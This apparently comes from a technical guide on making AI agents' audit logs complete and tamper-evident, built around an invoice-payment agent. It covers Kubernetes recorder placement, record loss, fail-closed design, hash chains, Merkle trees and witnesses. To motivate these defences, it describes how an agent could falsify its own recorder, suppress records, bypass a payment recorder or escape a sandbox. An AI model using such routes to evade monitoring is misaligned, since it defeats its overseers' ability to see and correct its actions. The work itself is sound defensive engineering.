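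A proxy on each node can record connections that the agent does not report. Istio introduced this design in 2022 as ambient mode, in which a proxy called ztunnel handles the traffic of all the pods on its node. Jackson and colleagues argue, in part, that applications are complex and attackers' main target, so the keys should not be in the same pod as the application. A compromised application can still send any traffic, but it cannot control how ztunnel handles that traffic.

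ztunnel does not interpret the contents of the traffic. For the Marlow Paper payment, its log could show which pod connected to the bank and when, but not the amount or the account number. It also needs extensive privileges on the node and holds the private keys of every pod there. An attacker who took it over could impersonate all of those pods, though none on other nodes.

### A gateway in its own pod

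To process traffic based on its contents, ambient mode adds a separate proxy called a waypoint. It runs in its own pod under its own identity, with no special privileges. An attacker who took over a waypoint could read, change or drop all the traffic passing through it, but could not impersonate the applications. Operators can limit the damage by assigning fewer services to each waypoint.

For traffic leaving the cluster, Istio recommends combining an egress gateway, a proxy that outgoing requests must pass through, with a Kubernetes network policy that blocks other routes. If an application bypasses its sidecar, by accident or on purpose, the policy blocks the request.

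The invoice agent's payment recorder could work the same way. The company would move the recorder and the bank key into a separate pod, in a namespace that the agent's operators do not control. A network policy would let the agent's pod reach the recorder, the mail server, the ledger and the model provider, but not the bank. A second policy would let the recorder's pod reach the bank and the log store. Kubernetes could not enforce different network rules for the agent and the recorder if they shared a pod.

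Moving the recorder from a sidecar to a shared gateway makes it harder to tell which agent sent a request, because the gateway receives requests from many pods while a sidecar serves only one. Each agent can identify itself with a Kubernetes service account token, which the Kubernetes project suggests for programs that need to prove their identity to others in the same cluster. An agent can read its own token but can't use it to pose as another agent.

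The gateway's pod may also run on the same node as the agent's, and then the two still share a kernel unless the agent runs in a sandbox. The company can prevent this by reserving some nodes for gateways. A sandbox does not protect the gateway from the requests it accepts. Google warns that code inside a sandbox can attack any outside service it can reach, and that operators have to protect each of those services separately.

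### A recorder outside the sandbox

Sandboxes can interfere with kernel-level recorders. Under gVisor, an eBPF recorder on the node captures the Sentry's system calls instead of the agent's. Under Kata, the agent's calls go to the guest kernel, and Google notes that socket-tracing tools can access only the virtual machine's network interfaces. A company that adopts a sandbox should check what its kernel recorder still captures.

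gVisor has a replacement. According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, the Sentry can stream the application's actions, including every system call, to a process outside the sandbox. The operator chooses which actions to include, as gVisor (2022) explains, and one monitoring process can serve all the sandboxes on a machine. This gives the company a detailed record from a position that the agent can reach only by breaking the sandbox. If the agent did break the Sentry, it could falsify the stream from then on. gVisor therefore tells programmers who write a monitoring process to assume that an attacker has already exploited the Sentry.

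NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, logs network use. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every file access and network call* describes a proxy that records every attempted connection, along with its destination, its port, the program that made it, and whether the policy allowed it. These entries would include a refused connection to an unknown server, but not the account number in a payment. Despite its title, the document describes only blocking for files, not logging. OpenShell keeps the log only as long as its gateway exists, so a company that wants an audit log should copy the entries to permanent storage.

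Virtual machines use more resources than gVisor and take longer to start, though this matters little for one invoice agent that runs once a day. On Google's service, each Kata pod uses an extra quarter of a processor core and 130 mebibytes of memory, and takes one to two seconds to start. For 100 agents running at once, that is 25 cores and nearly 13 gibibytes. gVisor starts in less than 200 milliseconds. It needs a little memory for each pod's Sentry, and the rest of its overhead rises and falls with use. On Azure, Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* gives a default virtual machine size of one core and 2 GB of memory, which includes what the containers use.

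With peer pods, an extension of Kata described by Red Hat, a pod's virtual machine can also run on a different host from the node or in another cloud. A recorder on the node then shares neither a kernel nor a physical machine with the agent, but a sidecar would still run in the agent's virtual machine because it belongs to the same pod.

### Shared and dedicated recorders

| Recorder | What it shares with the agent | Cost | Agents that one failure affects |
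|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | The pod's network and resource allowance, the kernel, and any sandbox | One more container per agent | One |
| Collector on each node | The node, and its kernel unless the agent is in a sandbox | One program per node | All on the node |
| Proxy on each node | The same as a collector | One program per node, with extensive network privileges | All on the node |
| Gateway in its own pod | The cluster, and the kernel if both pods are on one node without a sandbox | One more pod, network policies and a slightly longer route | One if dedicated, otherwise all that use it |
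| Monitor outside the sandbox | Usually the physical machine | The sandbox's overhead, plus one program per machine | All on the machine, if they share a monitor |

The last column counts failures of one running copy, such as a crash or a bad setting. Engineers disagree about how much weight to give them. *Announcing Built On Envoy*, by Tetrate, which sells software based on Istio and Envoy, recommends a dedicated sidecar for high-risk applications, so that a compromise stays within a single instance. Jackson and colleagues reply that an attacker who exploits a serious flaw in one sidecar can probably repeat the attack on every other pod with the same software, so the flaw isn't really contained.

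Tetrate's advice deals with a compromised proxy that harms its neighbours. With agents, the greater danger is usually that the agent gets control of its own recorder, and a dedicated sidecar makes that easier. A dedicated gateway in its own pod limits both risks. It requires an extra pod for every agent, which is practical for a few agents that handle money but perhaps not for thousands that summarize documents. Istio's *Sidecar or ambient?* acknowledges that sidecars also use resources and add operational work, so the difference in overhead between a gateway and a sidecar may be small.

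### When a sidecar is enough

A sidecar is enough for an agent that cannot run code of its own choosing. If its tools only read mail, query a ledger and request payments, it cannot look for kernel flaws or probe the recorder's port. The company still has to give the recorder its own user account, credentials and resource limits, keep the containers' processes separate, and leave out any administration interface.

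A sidecar can also be enough for an agent with a shell if the sidecar only receives the agent's own notes and forwards them immediately. Those notes are only as reliable as the agent that writes them, so moving the recorder elsewhere would not make them more accurate.

The company should put the recorder outside the pod if any of these apply:

- The agent can run code that it has written or downloaded, and the log has to show what that code did.
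- The recorder holds a key that would let the agent act without leaving a record.
- The completeness of the log depends on redirecting the agent's network traffic.
- The agent's work involves finding security flaws, as it did for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The invoice agent met the conditions for a sidecar until the company gave it a shell to unpack compressed folders. The company could remove the shell and have an ordinary program unpack the folders before the agent starts. If it keeps the shell, it should move the bank key and the payment recorder to a gateway in a separate pod and run the agent's pod in a sandbox. The harness can still send its notes and the model's reasoning to the sidecar. An agent that took over the sidecar could falsify later notes, but earlier ones would already be in locked storage, and the gateway would still record every payment.

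## How records go missing and how gaps are found

Locked storage protects a record only after it arrives. Suppose the invoice agent's recorder sends records in batches and crashes while record 412, the request to pay £8,400 into the account ending in 7746, is still in memory. Every record in the log store would be genuine and unaltered, but the investigator would have no trace of the request.

Suppression prevents a record from being created or stored, while alteration changes an existing record. Methods that detect alteration do little against suppression. Shaw (2026) points out in *No Decision Without a Record* that a hash chain missing its newest entries still passes verification because every remaining link is intact. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the harness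 flagged all 28.

Records commonly go missing without bad intent, though an agent or an intruder might also suppress them on purpose. Some records are never created because of how a harness works. Among 395 unaltered harness records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that could mislead a reader. In at least 27 of these, the harness had dropped tool calls that the model requested.

Other records are created but lost on the way to storage. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions and, once in each run, stopped the log-forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds. All the logging software used its default settings. On average, the agents' own trace missed 19 per cent of actions and the receiving servers' access logs missed 30 per cent. About 6.8 per cent of actions left no evidence anywhere, even in the final state of the data. The runs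 lasted only about two minutes, so these figures show how much an outage can erase but do not estimate a typical company's losses.

### Buffers, overload and rotation

Most recorders collect records in a buffer and send them in batches, which takes less work than sending each one separately. If an agent takes 20 actions a second and the recorder sends a batch every 5 seconds, up to 100 records exist only locally, and a crash just before the next batch is sent loses them all. Sending every second reduces the maximum loss to 20 records. The recorder can also save its buffer on a volume that only it mounts, preferably one that outlasts the pod.

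When the log store is slow, the buffer fills up, and the recorder must drop old records, drop new ones, or make the sender wait. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking requests against rules, drops the oldest, according to Shaw. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes called OpenShift, once set its log collector to drop the newest to save memory, and later reported that this caused significant log loss. Making the sender wait loses nothing at first, but Red Hat warns that one slow destination can then halt all logging and that the nodes' disks may fill. An audit log should have its own buffer so that a flood of debugging messages cannot crowd out the payment records.

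Records sent through standard output can also be lost because the container runtime does not wait for the collector. It writes as fast as the container prints, and Red Hat notes that logs disappear if the collector reads more slowly. By default, Kubernetes keeps up to five 10-mebibyte log files, so a container that prints 1 mebibyte a second replaces everything in about 50 seconds, and a collector that is down for longer permanently misses some records. At 10 kibibytes a second, the five files last almost an hour and a half. The usual command for reading this output, `kubectl logs`, returns only the latest file, which covers at most 10 seconds at the faster rate.

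A collector can also lose lines when the node starts a new file. Red Hat's *Bug 1739558*, from 2019, describes how the collector rsyslog stopped reading a renamed file as soon as it reached the end, even though the runtime could still be writing to it. Another collector, fluentd, kept reading the old file for a set time. Fiedler (2019) reported in *Bug 1741955* that both collectors missed messages at high rates with 10-megabyte files, and recommended 50 megabytes. Larger files give a collector more time to recover from a short burst, but they don't help if the collector always reads more slowly than the container writes. Audit records sent to the recorder over a socket bypass the node's files.

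### Crashes and shutdown

If the recorder in the invoice agent's pod crashes, Kubernetes restarts it while the agent keeps running. If the recorder keeps crashing, Kubernetes waits before each restart. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* gives a default delay of 10 seconds, which doubles each time up to five minutes. The first five delays add up to more than five minutes without a recorder.

Records can be lost even during a normal shutdown. Kubernetes gives all the containers in a pod a shared grace period, 30 seconds by default, in which to finish. It signals the main containers to stop first, and signals the sidecars only after the last main container has ended. If the harness takes 28 seconds to finish an invoice, a recorder running as a sidecar has two seconds to send its remaining records. If the harness uses the whole period, Kubernetes ends all the remaining containers together after a short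 extra delay.

This order favours the main program. The Kubernetes documentation describes a sidecar's graceful end as "less important" and advises operators to ignore the error codes that sidecars return at shutdown. That advice is reasonable for most sidecars, but operators who follow it for a recorder will not notice when Kubernetes has killed it with records unsent. To reduce this risk, the company can set a longer grace period and have the harness start no new calls once Kubernetes has asked it to stop. If the recorder also sends each record immediately, few will be unsent when it is killed.

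When a pod is forcibly deleted, Kubernetes removes it from its list without waiting for confirmation that the containers have stopped, and they may keep running indefinitely. An investigator should therefore not treat the time of a forced deletion as the time of the agent's last action.

### A ledger under load

In September 2026, Jing measured how complete a log stays when several programs use it at once. Jing's system places four roles between the agent and the operating system: a planner drafts actions, a policy gate rules on them, an executor runs the ones that pass, and an auditor reviews the ledger. The ledger is an append-only file with one record per line, covering each ruling, execution, receipt and close-out. Jing ran up to 313 test cases on eight versions of the system, all on one Windows computer. The cases included ordinary work, dangerous commands, attempts to get around the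 gate, and deliberately broken settings.

When the cases ran one after another, the three most complete versions recorded every step of every case. The result was very different when several programs wrote to the ledger at the same time:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost at first | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

The colliding writes also left 12 torn lines, each containing only part of a record. The programs that read the ledger skipped these lines without warning, so nobody would have known the ledger was damaged. Jing's fix locks the file during each write, writes each record in one operation, and waits until the record is on disk. This made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Jing also recommends a separate check that counts unreadable lines.

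The executor looks up an approval before it acts, and these lookups became slower as the ledger grew. Because every search read the whole file, finding a new record in a 50,000-line ledger took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Searching from the end reduced these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 lines within a month or two. Jing also notes that an earlier figure of 4 to 6 milliseconds came from an empty ledger.

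The exact loss rates depend on Jing's software and computer, but a log that passes every test with one writer can still lose nearly a third of its records in a busy system. A company should test its recorder at the highest load it expects, with a ledger as long as the one it plans to keep.

### Recording before acting

The hardened pod avoids buffer losses because its recorder sends a payment to the bank only after the log store has confirmed the record. Any weaker order leaves a gap. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) explains that a system that answers before saving the evidence cannot guarantee that the evidence will survive, because a crash immediately after the answer erases it. The paper's software returns a signed receipt showing whether the record was safely on disk, so the receiver at least knows which guarantee it has.

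Shaw tested this order on a service that rules on agents' tool calls. The service writes each ruling to a database and answers only after the database has saved it to disk. If it cannot save the ruling, it returns an error. Shaw ran it 70 times, mostly with one of 13 faults, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or full storage. The service gave 125,112 rulings, and a separate checker found a record of every one.

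Shaw then let the database confirm each record before it was on disk. Over five runs with a database crash, seven rulings vanished after the service had announced them, at least one in each run. The hash chain passed verification every time. The test shows that the checker can detect losses and that the database must not confirm a record until it is on disk. But Shaw built both the service and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test a power failure.

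Waiting for confirmations slows a single agent only slightly. If each confirmation takes 4 milliseconds, 1,000 calls take 4 seconds longer, or 13 seconds longer at the 13 milliseconds that Shaw measured under light load. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking and recording a call, compared with 1 to 30 seconds for a typical reply from a model. At those reply times, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would spend at least a quarter of an hour waiting for the model.

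Speed becomes a problem when many agents share one log, because a hash chain can take only one record at a time. In Shaw's tests, one chain typically supported 58.5 rulings a second with 99 per cent of answers arriving within half a second, though in one of five repetitions it supported only 19. At 58.5 rulings a second, a chain could serve at most two agents that each take 20 actions a second. Splitting records across chains helps, as 16 chains together accepted 215 records a second, compared with 77 for one. Keeping the database near the service also helps, because each record needs several exchanges between the two. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to every exchange, the service handled about one ruling a second.

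### Why each action needs two records

A record made before an action shows only what the recorder was about to do. In Shaw's tests, the log contained 287 rulings that never reached the program that requested them. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second limit at which Shaw's client software stops waiting. Shaw concludes that such a log lists decisions rather than executions.

A record made only afterwards has the opposite fault. If the recorder crashes after the bank has taken the £8,400 and before it has saved anything, the money is gone and the log is empty. The invoice agent's recorder therefore makes an intention record, number 412, and a result record, number 413. An investigator can read the four possible combinations as follows:

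| Records in the log | What happened to the payment | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and result | The bank answered, and the result contains its answer | Nothing further |
| Intention only | The money may or may not have gone out | Ask the bank before trying again |
| Result only | The log has lost a record or contains a false one | Look for the missing number |
| Neither | No payment went through the recorder, or both records are missing | Check the bank's list of payments |

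*Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, uses the same order for network connections. It records its decision before the connection opens and completes the record afterwards.

If the recorder restarts, finds an intention without a result and simply sends the payment again, the bank may pay Marlow Paper's invoice twice. The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the receiving service can recognise the repeat and return its first answer. If the bank supports such keys, the recorder could use the run and call numbers as the key.

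The same idea can keep duplicates out of the log, but it is easy to get wrong. Shaw's service uses idempotency keys, yet Shaw read the code and found that a retry could still create a second record if the first had reached the disk and only the confirmation was lost. Saving the key and the record in a single database operation would fix this.

### Fail closed or fail open

If a system must record each action before the agent takes it, the log store may be unavailable when the agent needs to act. The system fails closed if it then stops the agent, and fails open if it lets the agent continue unrecorded. The original sidecar pattern failed open, which Burns and Oppenheimer counted as a benefit. Failing open is usually right for a web server, because a missing log line doesn't affect the visitor.

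The argument for failing closed is that recording tends to fail when other things are going wrong, which is when the company most needs the log. Failing open also lets anyone who can disrupt the recorder create a period without records. But failing closed stops the agent's work whenever logging fails, so a full disk at the log store could leave dozens of suppliers unpaid. Shaw describes a recorder for agents, NovaFabric, that fails open on the principle that recording must never stall the agent.

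Drafts submitted to the IETF take both sides. According to Shaw, one requires a record before any high-risk action, and another holds that programs which only observe an agent should generally fail open. The two positions are compatible if the company makes the choice separately for each tool. It can compare the harm from a delay with the harm from an unrecorded action, and ask whether anyone else has a record. For the invoice agent, that gives:

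| Tool | When recording fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send payments | Closed | A payment is hard to reverse, and an invoice can usually wait a few hours |
| Run shell commands | Closed | A command can do almost anything, and no outside service records it |
| Read mail | Open | Reading changes nothing, and the messages stay on the mail server |
| Query the ledger | Open | A query changes nothing, and the ledger keeps its own query log |

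During an outage, the agent could then keep reading invoices and checking them against the ledger, but it could not pay them. A clerk could make an urgent payment directly through the bank, which is better than an override that lets the agent pay without a record.

When a tool fails open, the system should leave a gap marker, an entry showing that something ran without the usual record. *Tracekit Box* includes in its marker the kind of record that went missing, how many were dropped and why. Without a marker, a reader cannot tell an action that never happened from one that the recorder missed.

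Shaw tested both choices in 17,810 calls, crashing the database, the service or a cache partway through most runs. Every call set to fail closed that ran had a recorded permission. During the database crashes, 199 of 2,183 calls set to fail closed did not run. All 1,888 calls set to fail open ran, 62 with only a gap marker. Shaw's client software writes these markers on the client side, so they are good evidence of an accident but weak evidence against an agent that controls the client.

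Failing closed has to be set up and tested. The product Shaw studied fails open unless the operator changes a setting. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, for example by making the ledger unwritable, the system failed closed in only 87.5 per cent of cases.

If the recorder in the hardened pod crashes, payments stop because only the recorder has the bank key, but the shell keeps working. Kubernetes can be set to restart every container in a pod when one of them exits with a chosen code, so a failing recorder could stop the agent too, and the agent would start again only once the recorder was ready. If the log store is down but the recorder is still running, the recorder has to refuse payments, and the harness has to check with the recorder before running a command.

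### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and counts

The simplest way to find a gap is to number the records. If the log store has records 411, 412 and 414, then 413 is missing. But numbering reveals only losses that occur after the number is assigned, so the recorder's numbers can reveal records lost between it and the log store, but not notes that never reached the recorder. If the harness also numbers its calls, a jump from call 88 to call 90 reveals an accidental loss at that earlier stage. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about groups of agents, numbers each channel separately and states that these numbers cover only channels that pass through a recorder.

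Sequence numbers also cannot show that the end of a log is missing. If the last records, 413 to 431, vanish, the log store has an unbroken series up to 412, just as it would if the agent had stopped there.

A heartbeat limits this problem. The recorder sends a short record at fixed intervals, say every 10 seconds, even when the agent is idle, and includes the latest sequence number. If a heartbeat gives the latest number as 431 and the log store has nothing after 428, three records are missing. If no heartbeat arrives for 30 seconds, the recorder has probably failed or lost its connection. A program outside the pod has to check for missing heartbeats, because a recorder that has failed cannot report its own failure. Heartbeats can continue even when the agent's actions are not reaching the recorder.

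Each run ends with a closing record that gives the total number of records, for example "run 5531 ended after 431 records". If the log has no closing record, an investigator should assume that later records may be missing, even if the series has no gaps. Because Kubernetes may kill the recorder before it can write the closing record, the log store should list every run that started but has no closing record.

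Counts from the receiving service do not depend on the recorder. If the bank lists 37 payments for 17 November and the log has results for 36, either one record is missing or one payment bypassed the recorder. The investigator has to match the two lists entry by entry to find out which payment it was.

| What is missing | Sequence numbers | Heartbeat | Closing record | Bank's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
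| One record in the middle of a run | Reveal it | Does not add anything | Total doesn't match | Reveals it if it was a payment's only record |
| The last records before a crash | Do not reveal it | Reveals it, up to the last number sent | Is absent | Reveals missing payments |
| Everything after the recorder loses its connection | Do not reveal it | Stops arriving | Is absent | Reveals missing payments |
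| A payment that went around the recorder | Do not reveal it | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it | Reveals it |

### Estimating how many actions are missing

Some actions have neither a shared counter nor a receiving service that counts them. Theodoro adapts a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations, called capture-recapture. It compares two incomplete lists of the same actions, here the logs and the final state of the data. If *a* actions appear only in the logs, *b* only in the final state and *c* in both, the estimated number missing from both is

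*a* × *b* / *c*.

For example, suppose that 90 actions appear only in the logs, 30 only in the final state and 150 in both. The logs contain 150 of the 180 actions that the final state shows, or five in six. If the logs also contain five in six of the actions that the final state does not show, their 90 come from a total of 108, so 18 are missing from both. The formula gives the same answer: 90 × 30 / 150 = 18.

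In Theodoro's runs with outages, which had 316 to 353 actions each, the estimate was typically wrong by about four. Its 95 per cent range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults on the laptop. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97 to 90 per cent. A range based on gaps in the request numbers contained the true number in only 34 of the 277 runs, largely because each outage removed many records in a row.

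The estimate assumes that the two lists lose records for different reasons. When Theodoro compared only the two kinds of log, which had failed together, the range was right in only 10 runs. The estimate also assumes that the actions the logs lost are as visible in the final state as the actions they kept. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show, the range was right only 19 per cent of the time, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

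Capture-recapture estimates how many records are missing but cannot identify them. The company doesn't need it for the invoice agent's payments, since the bank has an exact list. It could be useful for the agent's shell commands, where the company could compare the recorded commands with the files that changed.

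## How changes to stored records are detected

The log store could hold all 431 records of the invoice agent's run even if somebody had changed the account number in record 412 from 7746 to 2291. Sequence numbers and counts don't reveal such a change. Retention-locked storage keeps the original, but a record can change before it gets there, for example in the recorder's buffer, or later in a copy given to the investigator. Cryptography can make these changes detectable. Engineers call a log with that property tamper-evident, whereas a tamper-proof log is one that nobody can alter.

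### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each record to the one before it. When the recorder writes record *j*, with content *D*ⱼ, it computes a chain value from that content and the previous chain value, and stores the result with the record:

*Y*ⱼ = H(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, *D*ⱼ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If somebody changes record 412, its stored chain value no longer matches its content. Replacing that value breaks the link to record 413, whose value must then be replaced too, and so on to the end of the log.

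The chain involves no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the file can also recompute the 20 chain values from record 412 to record 431 in a tiny fraction of a second, and the new chain will pass every check. A chain that the agent itself keeps therefore proves little about the agent. It shows that the file is internally consistent, which helps detect damage from a failing disk, but the agent could make a false file consistent too.

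The remedy is for someone else to keep a copy of a chain value. If an auditor saved the 32-byte value for record 431 on Tuesday evening, the auditor can use it to detect any later change to the first 431 records, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a different log that ends in the same value.

### Keys that protect earlier entries

A recorder cannot always reach an auditor after each entry. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a scheme for a machine that contacts a trusted machine only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer, and that an attacker might take over between contacts. The scheme is meant to prevent the attacker from reading earlier entries or changing them undetected.

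The two machines first agree on a secret key, *A*₁. Leaving encryption aside, the logging machine then does three things for each entry:

1. It computes the chain value, *Y*ⱼ = H(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, *D*ⱼ).
2. It computes a message authentication code for that value, *Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ), and stores this tag with the entry.
3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and destroys the old key.

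Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so someone who steals *A*₄ cannot work out *A*₃. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure. The trusted machine kept *A*₁ and can compute every later key from it.

Suppose an intruder takes over the invoice agent's recorder after its third entry:

| Entry | Content | Chain value | Tag | Key left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ledger gives the account ending 2291 | *Y*₁ = H(*Y*₀, *D*₁) | *Z*₁ = MAC(*A*₁, *Y*₁) | *A*₂ |
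| 2 | Agent requests £8,400 to the account ending 7746 | *Y*₂ = H(*Y*₁, *D*₂) | *Z*₂ = MAC(*A*₂, *Y*₂) | *A*₃ |
| 3 | Bank accepts the payment | *Y*₃ = H(*Y*₂, *D*₃) | *Z*₃ = MAC(*A*₃, *Y*₃) | *A*₄ |
| 4 | Whatever the intruder chooses | *Y*₄ = H(*Y*₃, *D*₄) | *Z*₄ = MAC(*A*₄, *Y*₄) | *A*₅ |

The intruder has the first three entries and *A*₄. To change 7746 to 2291 in entry 2 without being detected, the intruder would need new tags for entries 2 and 3, but the keys for those tags no longer exist on the machine. If the intruder changes the entry anyway, the trusted machine will find a mismatch at entry 2 when it recomputes the tags. Deleting entry 2 would also be detected, because the trusted machine would then check the old entry 3 with *A*₂ and the tag wouldn't match. However, the intruder can use *A*₄ to write a false entry 4 with a valid tag.

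The trusted machine has to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey treat a correct tag on the latest chain value as covering everything before it, but Ma and Tsudik (2008) point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that after a takeover, an intruder can alter old records, recompute the chain and tag its newest value with the current key. Checking the old tags reveals the change, so the flaw only delays detection, but the delay could be long if the full log reaches the trusted machine once a month.

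In the complete scheme, the machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from *A*ⱼ and the entry's type. The trusted machine can give a reader the key to a single entry, which lets the reader see that entry but not alter it or open others. The company could use this to show the accounts manager the payment records but not the text of suppliers' emails.

Schneier and Kelsey note that no method protects entries written after an intruder takes over the machine, because the machine then logs whatever the intruder wants. The log may not show when the takeover happened, since a careful intruder could log a fake attack hours after the real one. They add that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it. Prevention requires hardware that writes only once, such as a writable CD, a write-once disk or a paper printout.

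They add that the problem disappears if the machine has a reliable, fast and permanent connection to the trusted one, because it can then send each entry there immediately. The recorder in the hardened pod does this for payments. Forward-secure keys are more useful for a recorder that sends its records in batches or often loses its connection.

### Removing the newest entries

An intruder who deletes entry 3 leaves two entries whose chain values and tags are correct. Shaw pointed out this gap in ordinary hash chains, and forward-secure keys do not fully close it. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to detect the deletion at the next contact. Ma and Tsudik reply that the machine will not detect it without a record of how many entries there should be.

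An intruder who deletes entry 3 cannot add a new third entry to the shortened log, because that would need *A*₃, which the intruder does not have. The intruder therefore cannot supply a fresh entry or a closing record if the trusted machine requires one. But if the recorder sends nothing more, a deletion of entry 3 looks the same as a crash after entry 2.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine starts each log by writing an opening record and registering the log with the trusted machine, so an intruder cannot delete the whole log and pretend it never existed. To end the log, the logging machine writes a closing record and then destroys the current key, so anyone who takes over the machine afterwards has no key.

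Chain values stored elsewhere protect a log that is still open. The invoice agent's recorder already sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds with its latest sequence number. If the recorder adds its latest chain value to each heartbeat, and a program outside the pod stores the heartbeats, an intruder can remove at most the last 10 seconds of records without detection. Recorders can also store chain values for one another. Schneier and Kelsey describe two machines that each write the other's chain value into their own log, so an intruder would have to rewrite both logs to change one convincingly.

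Ma and Tsudik solve the problem differently, by keeping one tag for the entire log instead of one per entry. For each new entry, the machine computes

*µ*ⱼ = H(*µ*ⱼ₋₁, MAC(*A*ⱼ, *D*ⱼ))

and erases both the old *µ* and the entry's own code. After three entries, an intruder finds only *µ*₃. A log of two entries would need *µ*₂, which the machine has erased and which nobody can compute from *µ*₃. This also saves space, because Schneier and Kelsey's scheme stores at least 64 bytes of chain values and tags per entry at modern key lengths.

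With a single tag, one wrong entry out of a million makes the check fail for the whole log, and investigators can't tell which entry it was. Keeping the individual codes as well would locate the change, but anyone could then combine the first few codes into a valid tag for a shortened log.

### Merkle trees and consistency proofs

Checking one record against the end of a hash chain means recomputing every link in between. If an auditor wants to check an early record in a log of a million, the company has to send at least tens of megabytes of data. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) instead arrange the hashes in a tree. In their slides, they report a rate of more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second.

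Such a structure is called a Merkle tree. The log server hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the root. With seven records, the tree looks like this:

```text
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \       /  \
       g     h     i    \
      / \   / \   / \    \
     1   2 3   4 5   6    7
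```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the server sends the auditor an inclusion proof made up of *g*, *l* and the hash of record 4. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4 to get *h*, combines *g* and *h* to get *k*, and combines *k* and *l* to get the root. If this root matches the one the auditor already has, the record is genuine.

A consistency proof shows that the server has only added records since the auditor last looked. When the log had four records, its root was *k*. Now that it has seven, the server sends *l*, the hash covering the three new records, and the auditor checks that *k* and *l* combine to give the new root. If the server had changed any of the first four records, the result would not match. Other sizes can need a few more hashes; going from three records to seven takes four.

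The proofs stay small because each extra level of the hash tree doubles the number of records it can hold. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the exact rules for a system in which public logs list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. For 1,048,576 records and 32-byte hashes, an inclusion proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof takes at most 21, or 672 bytes. Before hashing, the system also puts one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each inner node, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as a record.

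Each record in the payments log should include a random value. Without it, a reader who could guess most of record 4 could test possible account numbers against that record's hash, which is included in the proof for record 3.

### Witnesses

A consistency proof works only if the auditor has kept an earlier root. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide from a project that supports such logs, advises people who rely on a log to keep their own copies of its roots. If they instead get the old root from the log server with the proof, a server that has rewritten the log can supply a false root and a proof that matches it.

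Even careful auditors can miss a server that keeps two versions of the log, one for the company's managers and another for its auditors. Each version only adds entries, never changing or removing old ones, so it passes every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log can evade their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses guard against a log that shows conflicting versions to different users. A witness is an outside party that stores the latest root it has seen from a log, requires a consistency proof for each new root, and signs the root if the proof is correct. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines the signature as a statement that the witness has verified this consistency. One signature shows only what that witness saw, so users ask for several. Suppose a log has five witnesses and its users accept a root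 with three signatures. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do.

Witnesses need no access to the records, so the company can use outside witnesses without showing them suppliers' bank details. However, this means their signatures do not show that the records are correct. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* gives the example of a log of firmware (the software built into devices), where a witness cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Similarly, a witness to the payments log would sign a root that covers the £8,400 payment without knowing that the money went to the wrong account.

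The company wouldn't have to build this itself. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda says compatible tools and public infrastructure for such logs already exist, and that they protect against conflicting versions of a log better than Certificate Transparency does.

### Nitro

Most of these schemes assume that the recorder can tag an entry before an intruder reaches it. This is difficult for a recorder in the kernel, because many such recorders queue events and process them a moment later. An attacker who gains administrator rights quickly enough can alter the queue before then. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a recorder designed to prevent this.

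In Nitro's threat model, an intruder starts without administrator rights and makes system calls to gain them. Nitro runs as eBPF programs inside the kernel and tags each of these calls as it happens, before the attack succeeds. Once the intruder has full control, they may be able to alter the records in memory and on disk, but the keys for the earlier records are gone. The model assumes that the intruder cannot read keys from kernel memory before that point, and that the log is regularly sent to another, trusted machine for checking.

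This closely fits the case of an agent that escapes its container through a kernel flaw. An investigator would most want the system calls that led to the escape, and Nitro would already have tagged them.

Nitro keeps a running tag *T* in memory. For each message *M* and current key *K*, it computes

*T* ← *T* ⊕ MAC(*K*, *M*)

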